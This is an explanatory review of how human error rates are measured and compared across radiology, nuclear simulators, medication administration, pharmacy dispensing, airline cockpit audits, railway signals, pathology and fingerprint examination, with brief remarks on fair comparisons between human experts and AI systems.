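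One proposed cause is that people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. If this were the whole explanation, slowing them down should help. Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback on accuracy. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that participants had become more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

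Whatever the cause, the effect distorts comparisons between people and machines. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, whereas a standard laboratory search has a target in half the trials. A test set in which half the scans show cancer encourages radiologists to find it.

Suppose that radiologists miss 10% of cancers in a test where cancers are common, but 30% at work, where cancers are rare. Suppose also that an AI system misses 20% in the test. If the system scores each scan separately against a fixed threshold, a long run of healthy scans doesn't affect it, so it will miss 20% of similar cancers at work too. The radiologists do better in the test, but when screening 10,000 women, 40 of whom have cancer, they would miss 12 cancers and the system would miss 8. The radiologists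 might raise fewer false alarms than the system, because people also tend to raise fewer when they expect few cancers. Among the 9,960 healthy women, each percentage point in the false alarm rate means about 100 unnecessary recalls. A fair comparison needs the rates of both misses and false alarms, measured at the prevalence radiologists meet at work.

The prevalence effect should also hinder people who check an AI system's output. As the system improves, its errors become rarer, and checkers are likely to miss a larger share of those that remain.

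### Nuclear crews in simulators

Simulators let researchers study professionals doing something close to their real work. The NRC collects records of nuclear crews' training sessions in a database called SACADA, which one American plant has used since 2012. Chang and Franklin (2018), in *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*, describe how instructors set out the conditions of each task before a crew attempts it. The plant then records whether the crew performed satisfactorily, so the database contains successes as well as failures. By 2018 it held about 25,000 records, each covering one crew's attempt at one task.

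Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, used these records to estimate how often crews would fail to start "feed and bleed", an emergency method of cooling a reactor by pumping water in and letting it out through a valve. The table compares their counts for fairly standard conditions with some harder cases from the NRC's collection.

| Task | Conditions | Failures | Error rate | Source |
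|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Familiar emergency | 2 of 155 | 1.3% | Kim and colleagues |
| Deciding | Familiar emergency | 4 of 1,169 | 0.3% | Kim and colleagues |
| Acting | Familiar emergency | 1 of 420 | 0.2% | Kim and colleagues |
| Diagnosing | Anomalous scenario | 8 of 69 | 12% | Xing and colleagues |
| Deciding | Anomalous scenario | 1 of 92 | 1.1% | Xing and colleagues |
| Starting feed and bleed | Two faulty gauges | 7 of 10 | 70% | Xing and colleagues |

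The last row comes from the international study at Halden. Crews had to start feed and bleed once the water gauges on two of the three steam generators read below 12%. Two gauges had stuck at 16% and 14%, so the crews never saw that reading. They were also busy trying to restore cooling another way, which seemed to be working. By contrast, three analyses of the SACADA records put the chance of failing at feed and bleed at 1.9%, 3.9% and 6.1%. The analysts disagreed about where the task began and which records were similar enough to count, but misleading instruments affected the failure rate far more than the choice of method did.

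Many of these rates rest on very few failures. One failure in 420 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 75. The rates also depend on how much work counts as one task. In a Korean database called HuREX, operators made 4.3 errors per 10,000 attempts (0.043%) at gathering a piece of information, far below the 1.3% for monitoring in the table. But HuREX counts elementary tasks within a single instruction, whereas a SACADA task can cover several steps of a procedure. The HuREX error rate was about 4.5 times as high when operators also had urgent extra tasks.

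Xing and colleagues find that the lowest measured error rates are between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for noticing a signal or carrying out an action under good conditions, and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for diagnosis. EPRI's minimum values of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million for the easiest actions are well below the range these data support. Xing and colleagues' collection was a draft, and they warned users to verify its entries. The NRC has since released a final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), and a companion volume, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025).

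### Stakes, fatigue and colleagues

Crews seem to respond about as quickly in a simulator as in a real accident, even though nobody dies if they fail in the simulator. In six real accidents in which a steam generator tube burst, operators took 18.5 minutes on average to isolate the damaged generator, and three American crews took 19 minutes in a simulator. But similar timing doesn't prove a similar error rate. Chang and Franklin list stress, which the main nuclear databases don't record, among the reasons for adjusting simulator error rates before applying them to real accidents.

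It isn't obvious which way the adjustment should go. Higher stakes might make people more careful. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports experiments in which unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although prevalence had a stronger effect. But pressure can also greatly increase errors. Leon and Revelle gave 120 students a series of analogy problems and told some of them that each problem would soon disappear from the screen, although they actually had enough time. Those students made errors on 4.6% of easy problems and 37.5% of hard ones, compared with 1.2% and 8.3% for students who worked without a time limit.

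Experiments on fatigue usually last minutes or days, so they can miss the tiredness and the adaptation that build up over years in a job. Xing and colleagues report that errors in detecting signals begin to increase after about 20 minutes of sustained attention and roughly double by 40 minutes. Sleeping less than five hours a night over a long period can quadruple error rates. But nurses and plant operators who work shifts all year cope better at night than people who work shifts only occasionally.

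Most of the spreadsheet experiments also had people work alone, though colleagues can make a large difference. When Panko and Halverson had people build spreadsheets alone, in pairs and in groups of four, the error rates were 5.6%, 3.8% and 1.9% of cells. Even so, 7 of the 11 spreadsheets built by groups of four contained at least one error. Nuclear crews routinely work together, but Kim and colleagues report that in the Korean records, operators reviewing their own and each other's work failed to correct between 50% and 90% of errors, depending on the type of task.

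## Errors counted at work by observers and in incident records

Simulated work leaves out much of a real shift, such as a patient interrupting a drug round with a question. Researchers count errors on the job by watching people work or by using an organisation's records. Observers see harmless errors as well as harmful ones and know how many opportunities for error there were, but they can watch only a small sample of work, and their presence may change how people behave. Records can cover millions of occasions but include only errors that somebody noticed and wrote down or that equipment logged.

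### Doses given by nurses

In hospital studies, an observer usually follows a nurse on a drug round, notes every dose and compares the notes with the prescriptions. Berdot, Gillaizeau and colleagues explain in *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* (2013) that the usual denominator for the error rate is the number of doses ordered plus any given without an order. An error is any departure from the prescription, so a nurse who gives a wrongly prescribed drug as ordered makes no error in these studies.

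Keers, Williams and colleagues (2013) reviewed 91 such studies in *Prevalence and Nature of Medication Administration Errors in Health Care Settings*. The median error rate was 19.6% if doses given at the wrong time counted as errors and 8.0% if they did not. The table also includes two other reviews, one by Berdot and colleagues and one called *Drug administration errors in Latin America*, and two smaller studies, *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital* and *The impact of a novel medication scanner on administration errors*.

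| Source | What it covers | Error rate with timing errors | Error rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keers and colleagues | 91 studies (median) | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Berdot and colleagues | 15 studies with timing errors, 34 without (medians) | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| *Drug administration errors in Latin America* | Regional review (median) | 32% | 9.7% |
| *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital* | One hospital | 27.6% | 7.5% |
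| *The impact of a novel medication scanner on administration errors* | 1,069 doses, before the scanner | 69.1% | 4.8% |

The rates run from about 5% to 10% without timing errors, and the range is far wider with them. The nurses in the last row could be called 95% reliable if timing errors are excluded, or 31% reliable if they are included. Timing error rates also depend on how much leeway a study allows. In Berdot and colleagues' review, the median rate was 26.9% in studies that allowed 30 minutes either side of the scheduled time and 5.4% in those that allowed an hour. These were different hospitals, but the allowance probably explains much of the difference.

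The rates also combine very different kinds of error. Berdot and colleagues give medians of 1.6% for missed doses, 1.4% for wrong doses and 0.3% for drugs not prescribed for that patient. The last figure matches the low end of THERP's range for routine operations. Error rates are much higher for intravenous drugs. Keers and colleagues found a median of 53.3%, excluding timing errors, when observers could count several errors in one dose.

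Most of these errors do little damage. In the teaching hospital, 94% were unlikely to cause lasting harm and 6% were serious, which would still mean more than 200 serious errors a month across its 800 beds. Berdot and colleagues could compare severity across 18 studies, none of which had observed a fatal error. Fatal errors may still happen, but too rarely for such studies to observe. If one dose in a million were fatal, someone who watched 5,000 doses would have a 0.5% chance of seeing one.

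### Prescriptions filled by pharmacies

Pharmacists seem to make fewer errors. *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (2023) pooled 62 studies and found an overall error rate of 1.6%, although the rates in individual studies ranged from zero to 33.3%. The rates differ partly because most studies divided errors by items dispensed, while others used doses or patients.

Observation can also show how many errors staff catch. Flynn, Dorris and colleagues (2002) inspected 5,784 prescriptions at 50 American pharmacies and found errors in 91 (1.57%). Pharmacy staff caught errors in another 74 (1.28%) before they reached the customer. Staff therefore made errors in about 2.9% of prescriptions and caught 45% of those errors. They caught 55% of errors in pharmacies that kept each patient's prescriptions in a separate bin, and 35% in pharmacies that didn't.

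Even a low error rate produces many errors in a busy pharmacy. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2017) used a similar rate, 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions, to calculate that a pharmacy filling 250 prescriptions a day makes about four errors.

The pharmacies that Flynn, Dorris and colleagues observed had agreed to take part, perhaps because they expected to do well, and their staff knew they were being watched. In *Dispensing errors and counseling quality in 100 pharmacies* (2009), Flynn, Barker and colleagues instead sent trained shoppers with a prescription for one of five drugs to randomly selected chain pharmacies. The error rate was 22%, 14 times the rate in the observed pharmacies.

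The observer's presence probably doesn't explain all of this gap. The sample was only one prescription at each of 100 pharmacies, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. The five drugs may also have been harder to dispense or label than most. But the result still suggests that studies of volunteers who know they are being watched underestimate error rates, perhaps by a large factor.

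### Errors that nobody reports

Hospitals ask their staff to report errors, and those reports are the easiest source of figures. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared them with what observers and auditors found at two Sydney hospitals. Observers watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses, of which 2,043 (27.4%) had at least one error. Staff had reported none of these errors. Auditors found 12,567 prescribing errors in 3,291 patient records, and staff had reported about 1 in 800 of these prescribing errors.

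The hospital with more incident reports had the lower rate of prescribing errors, so anyone who used the reports to compare the two hospitals would have been wrong about which one prescribed more safely.

A later study at two Australian children's hospitals had much the same result. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, describe 5,137 observed doses with 2,883 errors, including 144 that harmed a child. Nobody had reported any of them. Because 144 is a small sample, the true reporting rate for such harmful errors could be as high as about 2%.

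In the same study, most of the potentially serious prescribing errors went unreported because staff didn't notice them. Auditors found 2,224 of these errors. Staff noticed 580, about a quarter, and only 25 of the 2,224 had an incident report. Encouraging staff to be more open could increase reporting of the errors they notice, but not of the rest. The share of all prescribing errors with a report was also nearly three times as high as in the earlier Sydney study, so there is no standard multiplier for turning a count of reports into an error rate.

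*The road to safer dispensing* describes a hospital dispensary where staff recorded 106 errors in 38,781 items during 2023. That is 0.27%, about a sixth of the pooled rate for pharmacies. The dispensary may have been unusually careful, or its staff may have failed to notice or record most of their errors.

Other kinds of record have gaps too. In a 1998 comparison of three ways to find injuries caused by drugs, Jha and colleagues identified 617 injuries. Reading patients' charts found 65% of them, a computer search of hospital data 45%, and voluntary reports 4%. Only 12% turned up in both the charts and the computer search. If each method had the same chance of finding every injury, that overlap would imply a true total of about 1,500. This estimate is probably too high because the methods suit different kinds of injury, but the three methods together probably still missed some.

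Reports also give a misleading picture of which errors are common. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed pilots' incident reports and found mostly lapses and mistakes, with relatively few slips, probably because pilots notice and correct most slips before anything worth reporting happens. ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, describes how reports also miss the shortcuts crews develop to get around clumsy procedures. Once everyone uses a shortcut, nobody thinks of it as something to report.

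### Three errors per flight

In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits behind the pilots on a scheduled flight and records errors, how the crew responded and what happened next. The University of Texas and Delta Air Lines began developing these audits in 1994. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) explains that the audits guarantee confidentiality because crews who feared punishment would put on an "angel performance". Confidentiality should help, but the pilots still know that the observer is there, so the audits probably undercount errors, especially shortcuts.

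Merritt and Klinect's figures come from more than 4,500 flights at 25 airlines. About 80% of flights had at least one crew error, with an average of about three per flight. The definition of error is broad and includes missed callouts, checklists done from memory and wrongly set instruments. Crews didn't notice or didn't respond to about 45% of the errors. About 25% of the errors had consequences, with 6% leading to another error and 19% to an "undesired aircraft state", such as flying at the wrong altitude or approaching the runway too fast.

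Crews did not respond to 45% of errors, and only 25% of errors had any consequences. At least 20% of all errors therefore had no consequences even though the crew did not respond to them.

Errors also cluster on some flights. If errors were spread at random, an average of three per flight would leave only 5% of flights without any, but the observers recorded none on 20%. Some flights are harder than others, and some crews are more careful. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that, in the same audits, crews who never deliberately broke a procedure made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, and crews who did break one made more. Both groups faced about the same number of outside difficulties, so harder flights don't seem to explain the difference.

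Airlines also differ widely. *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) gives results for three airlines. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that had consequences.

| Airline | Errors per flight | Share with consequences | Errors with consequences per 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 18% | 15 |
| B | 1.9 | 25% | 48 |
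| C | 2.5 | 7% | 18 |

Airline C's crews made almost three times as many errors as airline A's, but only slightly more errors that had consequences. They also faced far fewer outside difficulties (0.4 per flight, compared with 3.3 for airline A), so their errors may have been easier to handle without consequences. Ranking the airlines by consequential errors rather than all errors would put airline B last instead of airline C.

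Error rates also depend heavily on whether they include violations, which are deliberate departures from procedure. At one airline, violations made up 17% of errors in one fleet and 53% in another, so leaving them out would cut the second fleet's error rate by more than half. Helmreich and colleagues warn against treating their figures as industry norms.

Observers have also tried the method in aircraft maintenance. Werfelman (2013) describes a British study by Langer and Braithwaite in which 86% of observations contained errors, mostly procedural ones. Most of the errors were inconsequential, but 34% of observations included one that left the aircraft in an undesired state, for example with areas that nobody had checked for damage.

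### How a wrongly set altitude gets caught

Merritt and Klinect's figures can be used to follow one class of error, mistakes in handling the aircraft. A typical example is dialing the wrong altitude into the autopilot.

A pilot who enters a wrong number has the first chance to catch it. The display shows the entry, and a pilot who remembers the instruction may see that the number is wrong. Such corrections rarely appear in incident reports because nothing further happens.

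Airline procedures also require one pilot to verify what the other enters, but omitted cross-checks are among the most common procedural errors in the audits, close behind checklist errors. The two pilots' failures can be dependent, for example if both mishear the controller.

If neither pilot catches the error, the autopilot will take the aircraft to the wrong altitude, which the audits class as an undesired state. The crew may still notice during a routine instrument check. Otherwise the controller may see the wrong altitude on radar and call them. In Alexander's reports, most lapses and mistakes needed a controller to step in. Those reports overstate how often controllers are needed, because pilots seldom report errors they quickly caught themselves.

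By this stage, several people have had a chance to correct the error. If they all fail, an automatic collision warning may still alert the crew, and usually no other aircraft is nearby.

The archive gives a rough idea of how many handling errors get through the early checks. At three errors per flight, 1,000 flights would produce about 3,000 errors, of which about 1,000 would be in handling the aircraft. About 750 of the 3,000 would lead to another error or an undesired state, and three quarters of those, or roughly 560, would be handling errors. More than half of handling errors therefore have such consequences, compared with about one in nine procedural errors, such as missed callouts. An overall error rate that counts both kinds equally mostly reflects procedural errors, which less often have consequences.

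### Red signals, wrong-site operations and air accidents

Some records avoid the worst problems of incident reporting because the error is hard to hide. When a train passes a red signal, the signalling system usually detects it on the track beyond, even if the driver doesn't report it. In recent years, trains in Great Britain have passed around 300 red signals a year without permission.

Turning this into an error rate requires the number of red signals that drivers approached, which railways don't routinely count. Researchers at the University of Huddersfield have developed a way to estimate this number from data on train movements. Britain runs about seven million passenger trains a year. If each one approaches a single red signal, drivers pass roughly one in 23,000 of them, and if each approaches three, roughly one in 70,000. The rate also depends on whether a signal that turns green just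 before the train arrives counts as an opportunity for error.

Either rate is well below the one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 that nuclear researchers found for simple actions under good conditions. Yellow signals warn drivers that a red one is coming, and a horn sounds in the cab, so the rate describes drivers and signalling together, not unaided attention. It also varies widely between signals. In 1999 a driver passed signal SN109 at Ladbroke Grove in London when it was red and hit another train, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed that signal at red eight times in the previous six years.

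Operations on the wrong part of the body are also hard to hide once the patient wakes up. Kwaan and colleagues (2006) found 25 wrong-site operations among 2.8 million in the records of a Massachusetts malpractice insurer, or about one in 113,000, excluding the spine. They judged that the standard checks of the patient's identity and the site would have prevented only 8 of the 13 cases they could examine in detail. The count includes only cases that came to the insurer's attention, so the true rate may be higher. Leaving out the spine probably lowers the measured rate further, because surgeons can easily miscount vertebrae.

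Air accidents have some of the most complete records, but the accident rate still depends on what counts as an accident. The UN aviation agency counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, or 2.56 per million departures. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, put the rate for the same year at 1.13 per million flights. The rates differ in large part because IATA leaves out cases in which someone was hurt, for example by turbulence, but the aircraft had no major damage. IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or one in 5.8 million.

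These accident rates don't measure how often pilots err, because some accidents involve no crew error and almost all crew errors end without an accident.

### Why so few errors become disasters

At the three errors per flight recorded in cockpit audits and IATA's accident rate, pilots make about 2.7 million errors for every accident. The audits and the accident figures come from different years and airlines, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

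Most of the protection against accidents comes after an error has put the aircraft in an undesired state. About one error in five leads to such a state, so the checks inside the cockpit reduce the danger only about fivefold. Undesired states occur more than once every two flights, but accidents occur about once in 880,000 flights, so there are around 500,000 undesired states for every accident. Many are mild, such as taxiing too fast, and crews correct many of the others. Nearly all the rest end harmlessly because aircraft fly far apart, runways are longer than most landings need, and a crew badly placed for landing can climb away and try again.

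Railways build in similar margins. The track just beyond a British signal is usually kept clear, so a driver who overshoots by a short distance hits nothing. Since the Ladbroke Grove crash, the railway has also fitted many signals with equipment that automatically brakes a train if it passes a red light or approaches one too fast. This equipment makes deaths from drivers' inattention much less likely without making drivers more attentive.

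Hospitals have fewer such barriers. Giving the dose is often the last chance to stop an error from reaching the patient. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* cites an estimate of 37 million administration errors a year in English hospitals, of which 2.8 million could cause moderate or severe harm. Many hospitals now have nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug, and a computer warns them if the two don't match. The evidence suggests that scanning may reduce cases of the wrong drug, dose or patient but does little about timing errors. Results vary widely between hospitals, perhaps because staff use the scanners differently. In the scanner study mentioned earlier, the error rate excluding timing errors fell from 4.8% to 2.6%, but there were only 11 errors after the change, so the drop could be due to chance.

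Checklists also depend on the people using them. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a smaller drop, from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant. One explanation is that some surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. In the cockpit audits, checklist errors are the most common type of procedural error, even though airlines have used checklists for decades.

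Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue in *Behind Human Error* that detecting errors and recovering from them matter as much as preventing them. Continental Airlines took a similar approach with its audits. A 1996 audit found problems with checklists and a lack of clear rules on when a crew should abandon an approach. The airline changed its training and procedures, and by 2000 the number of approaches that failed to meet its criteria had fallen by 70%. Continental's own safety director reported this comparison, which had no control group, but the airline was measuring something much more common than crashes. Crashes are so rare that an airline would need millions of flights to learn whether a change had made them less likely.

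### Counting the times pilots save a flight

An error rate also leaves out the times a person prevents an accident that equipment, weather or someone else's error might have caused. The cockpit audits record some of these. Merritt and Klinect report an average of 4.2 "threats" per flight, which are difficulties from outside the crew, such as a storm, a fault in the aircraft or a late change of runway. Crews dealt with 90% of them without making an error as a result. They therefore managed almost four difficulties well per flight, compared with about three errors.

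In 2019, NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook tried to compare pilots' successes with their failures. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jet airliners made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. If human error caused 80% of these accidents, it caused about 310. An earlier review for American regulators had concluded that pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights, which would be almost 49 million flights. On these figures, pilots successfully handled a malfunction about 157,000 times for every accident caused by human error.

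This ratio is an estimate from two rough percentages, not a count of rescues. It also compares accidents, which are disasters, with malfunctions, most of which are minor. Many of the malfunctions would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them until landing. Counting rescues would require someone to judge what would have happened without the pilot, and two experts could easily disagree.

Holbrook and colleagues' central point still holds despite these problems. Investigators study the few hundred accidents in detail and hardly ever study the millions of flights on which people kept something from going wrong. Anyone who wanted to replace pilots with a machine would need to know how it handles those flights, and comparing error rates would not show this. The machine might never enter a wrong altitude but still be unable to handle a failure its designers had not foreseen.

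### High-reliability organisations and their critics

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few disasters: American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the power industry. Their work became known as research on high-reliability organisations. An aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a crowded, moving deck with a young crew, many of whom leave every year. The researchers found that orders came down the ranks in routine periods, but when work became intense, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

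Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such findings into general advice for organisations, including treating small failures as warnings and distrusting simple explanations. Hospitals have taken up these ideas enthusiastically. The research supports using the whole organisation as the benchmark when measuring human reliability.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had been more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some accidents are inevitable, however well people work, in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where trouble spreads too fast to stop. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two views using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear explosion, which fits the optimistic view, but Sagan found many close calls, some caused by the safeguards.

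In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wrongly wired and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway flashing his lights. A record of accidents would show nothing for that night, an error count would include at least the faulty wiring, and only a count of rescues would include the officer's action.

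Nancy Leveson and colleagues added in 2009 that reliability is different from safety, because an organisation can faithfully follow unsafe procedures. The original studies also had no comparison group. They covered only organisations with good records, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the habits they found were just as common in organisations that later had disasters.

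## Second readings of expert judgements

An observer on a drug round can tell that a nurse has given the wrong dose by checking the prescription. A chest X-ray comes with no record of the correct reading, so if a radiologist overlooks a small tumour and reports the film as normal, the error stays hidden until someone looks again or the patient falls ill. Errors by pathologists and fingerprint examiners stay hidden in the same way.

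### Ways of looking again

A blind second reading, in which another expert judges the same case without knowing the first answer, measures how often experts disagree. If two radiologists give different answers, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, and it misses every case in which both make the same error. Researchers can also give experts a case they judged months earlier, without telling them. An expert who gives a different answer the second time was wrong at least once, but this test misses errors that the expert repeats.

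Other studies re-examine the earlier scans of patients who were later found to have a disease. This finds errors that nobody noticed at the time, but the reviewers often know what to look for, which can raise the apparent error rate. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites a 1993 study of old mammograms from women who had since been diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers saw signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they read the mammograms blind and in 75% when they knew about the later findings.

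The most direct method uses cases with known answers, such as prints that researchers took from known fingers. Researchers can then count errors instead of disagreements, although the experts usually know they are taking a test.

### Radiologists miss 4% or 30%

Brady quotes error rates for radiologists of 3% to 5% of studies in daily practice and an average of 30% in retrospective research. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives similar rates, about 4% in ordinary practice and 33% for films that contain an abnormality.

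Much of the gap comes from whether misses are counted as a share of abnormal films or of all films. Suppose 120 of 1,000 films show an abnormality and a radiologist misses a third of them. Those 40 misses are 33% of the abnormal films but 4% of all films. The gap narrows when abnormalities are more common. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, 41% of 1,006 bone X-rays were abnormal and readers missed 67 findings. If each miss was on a different film, readers missed findings on 6.7% of all the X-rays, or about 16% of the abnormal ones.

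Retrospective studies also select patients whose disease was eventually found, and hindsight further raises the error rates they report. The daily rate, however, is probably too low, because second readers miss things too. The table gives some of the results Brady collected.

| Scans | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency X-rays | Two readers | Major disagreement on 5–9% |
| Brain and nerve scans | Specialist re-reads a general radiologist's cases | Major discrepancy in 13%, minor in 21% |
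| Abdominal and pelvic CT | Radiologist re-reads a colleague's cases blind | Major discrepancy in 26% |
| Abdominal and pelvic CT | Radiologist re-reads own cases blind | Major discrepancy in 32% |
| Earlier chest X-rays of lung cancer patients | Review after diagnosis | Visible but unreported lesion in 40% |

The two CT results come from three experienced radiologists who re-read 60 scans, half of which they had originally reported themselves. The sample is too small for the difference between 26% and 32% to mean much, but the radiologists were evidently no better at reproducing their own opinions than their colleagues'.

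Brady prefers the word "discrepancy" for many such cases, because competent radiologists can reasonably differ over what a shadow means. But 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors are failures to see an abnormality. In a review of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre, 22% happened because the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. A second reader has a good chance of catching an error like that, but may be no more likely than the first to interpret an ambiguous shadow correctly.

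### Pathologists and the borderline biopsy

When a scan looks suspicious, a pathologist often makes the diagnosis by examining tissue under a microscope. Elmore, Longton and Carney (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, tested how reliable such diagnoses are. Three experts agreed on a reference diagnosis for each of 240 breast biopsies, and 115 practising pathologists then read 60 each, using one slide per biopsy. Their diagnoses matched the reference 75.3% of the time.

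Agreement depended heavily on the diagnosis. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and atypia means cells that look abnormal but are not cancer. AuntMinnie's *Doctors often disagree on breast biopsy results* gives the first three rates, and the fourth follows from the overall rate.

| Experts' diagnosis | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
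| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% |
| Benign without atypia | 72 | about 87% |

Elmore and colleagues chose difficult specimens, so the overall figure probably overstates how often pathologists err at work. The figure also depends on the mix of cases. If a laboratory's biopsies were 70% benign, 5% atypia, 10% DCIS and 15% invasive cancer, the same pathologists would match the experts about 86% of the time.

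Some of the disagreements could change a patient's treatment. According to *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, the pathologists diagnosed DCIS, which usually leads to surgery, in 17.1% of the atypia cases and 2.2% of the benign cases.

Specialists also disagree. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists graded DCIS in 425 women as low, intermediate or high, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.50. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The correction matters when one answer is very common. Two readers who each called a random 95% of slides benign would agree on about 90% of them, but their kappa would be zero.

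### How fingerprint examiners trade one error for another

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with one from a known person. They can declare a match, rule one out, call the comparison inconclusive, or reject a print as too poor to use. Wrongly declaring a match (a false positive) may help convict an innocent person, and wrongly ruling one out (a false negative) may let a guilty person go free.

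In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues ran a "black-box" study, which measures examiners' answers without asking how they reached them. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints, including non-matching pairs that a search of 58 million people's prints had picked out as similar. The examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of different fingers (0.15%) and wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches, an error rate about 50 times as high. Most examiners (85%) wrongly excluded at least one match, though 65% of all examiners had said they were unaware of ever having done so since their training.

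Ruling out a match usually takes less information than declaring one, and the matching pairs in the test included more poor-quality prints. Ulery and colleagues also point to a professional culture that treats a false match as the more serious error. Examiners demand strong evidence before declaring a match and accept that they will miss more matches as a result. An examiner who is too cautious is of little use. One participant made no false exclusions but identified only 16% of the matching pairs. An AI system could also achieve a very low false-positive rate by being this cautious, so a comparison needs to include how often each side reached a conclusion.

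Researchers disagree about how to count inconclusive answers. In a study of handwriting examiners, 114 of 3,713 decisions on samples by different writers were false matches, a rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued for leaving inconclusive answers out of the denominator, which raises the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, replied that they had reported both rates and don't count inconclusive answers as correct either.

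### Second examiners and repeat tests

No two fingerprint examiners in the 2011 study made the same false positive, so a blind check by a second examiner would probably have caught all six. It would have caught most false negatives too. If two examiners' misses were independent, both would exclude a true match 0.56% of the time (7.5% × 7.5%). Ulery and colleagues put the figure higher, at 0.85%, because some pairs of prints mislead many people. A second examiner would therefore repeat about 11% of the first one's false exclusions, close to the 12% that THERP's equation for low dependence gives. Many laboratories, however, don't check exclusions at all.

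Fingerprint examiners also change their own decisions. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89% of their declared matches and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. They repeated only 30% of their false negatives and none of the four false positives retested, so most of these errors were evidently not firm judgements. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the variation between examiners to differences in how much evidence each considers enough.

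### Later studies of forensic examiners

Later studies found the same preference for avoiding false matches. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (2025) repeated the fingerprint test with 156 examiners and prints from a newer FBI database. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a similar test on palm prints. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) tested comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases.

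| Evidence | Examiners | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 169 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Fingerprints, 2025 | 156 | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Palm prints | 226 | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Bullets | 173 | 0.66% | 2.87% |
| Cartridge cases | 173 | 0.93% | 1.87% |

The 2025 rates include prints that examiners rejected as unusable. Without those, the false-negative rate is about 5%, which is fairer to compare with 7.5%. One examiner made most of the false matches in that study, so the average false-match rate is not typical of the examiners who took part.

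Even a 0.2% false-positive rate can matter when few of the pairs are true matches. The examiners in the 2025 study correctly identified 62.6% of the matching pairs. At those rates, if half of 10,000 pairs matched, about 10 of 3,140 declared matches (0.3%) would be false. If only one pair in 20 matched, as when a database search returns 20 candidates, about 19 of 332 declared matches (nearly 6%) would be false. A blind second check should remove most of these false matches.

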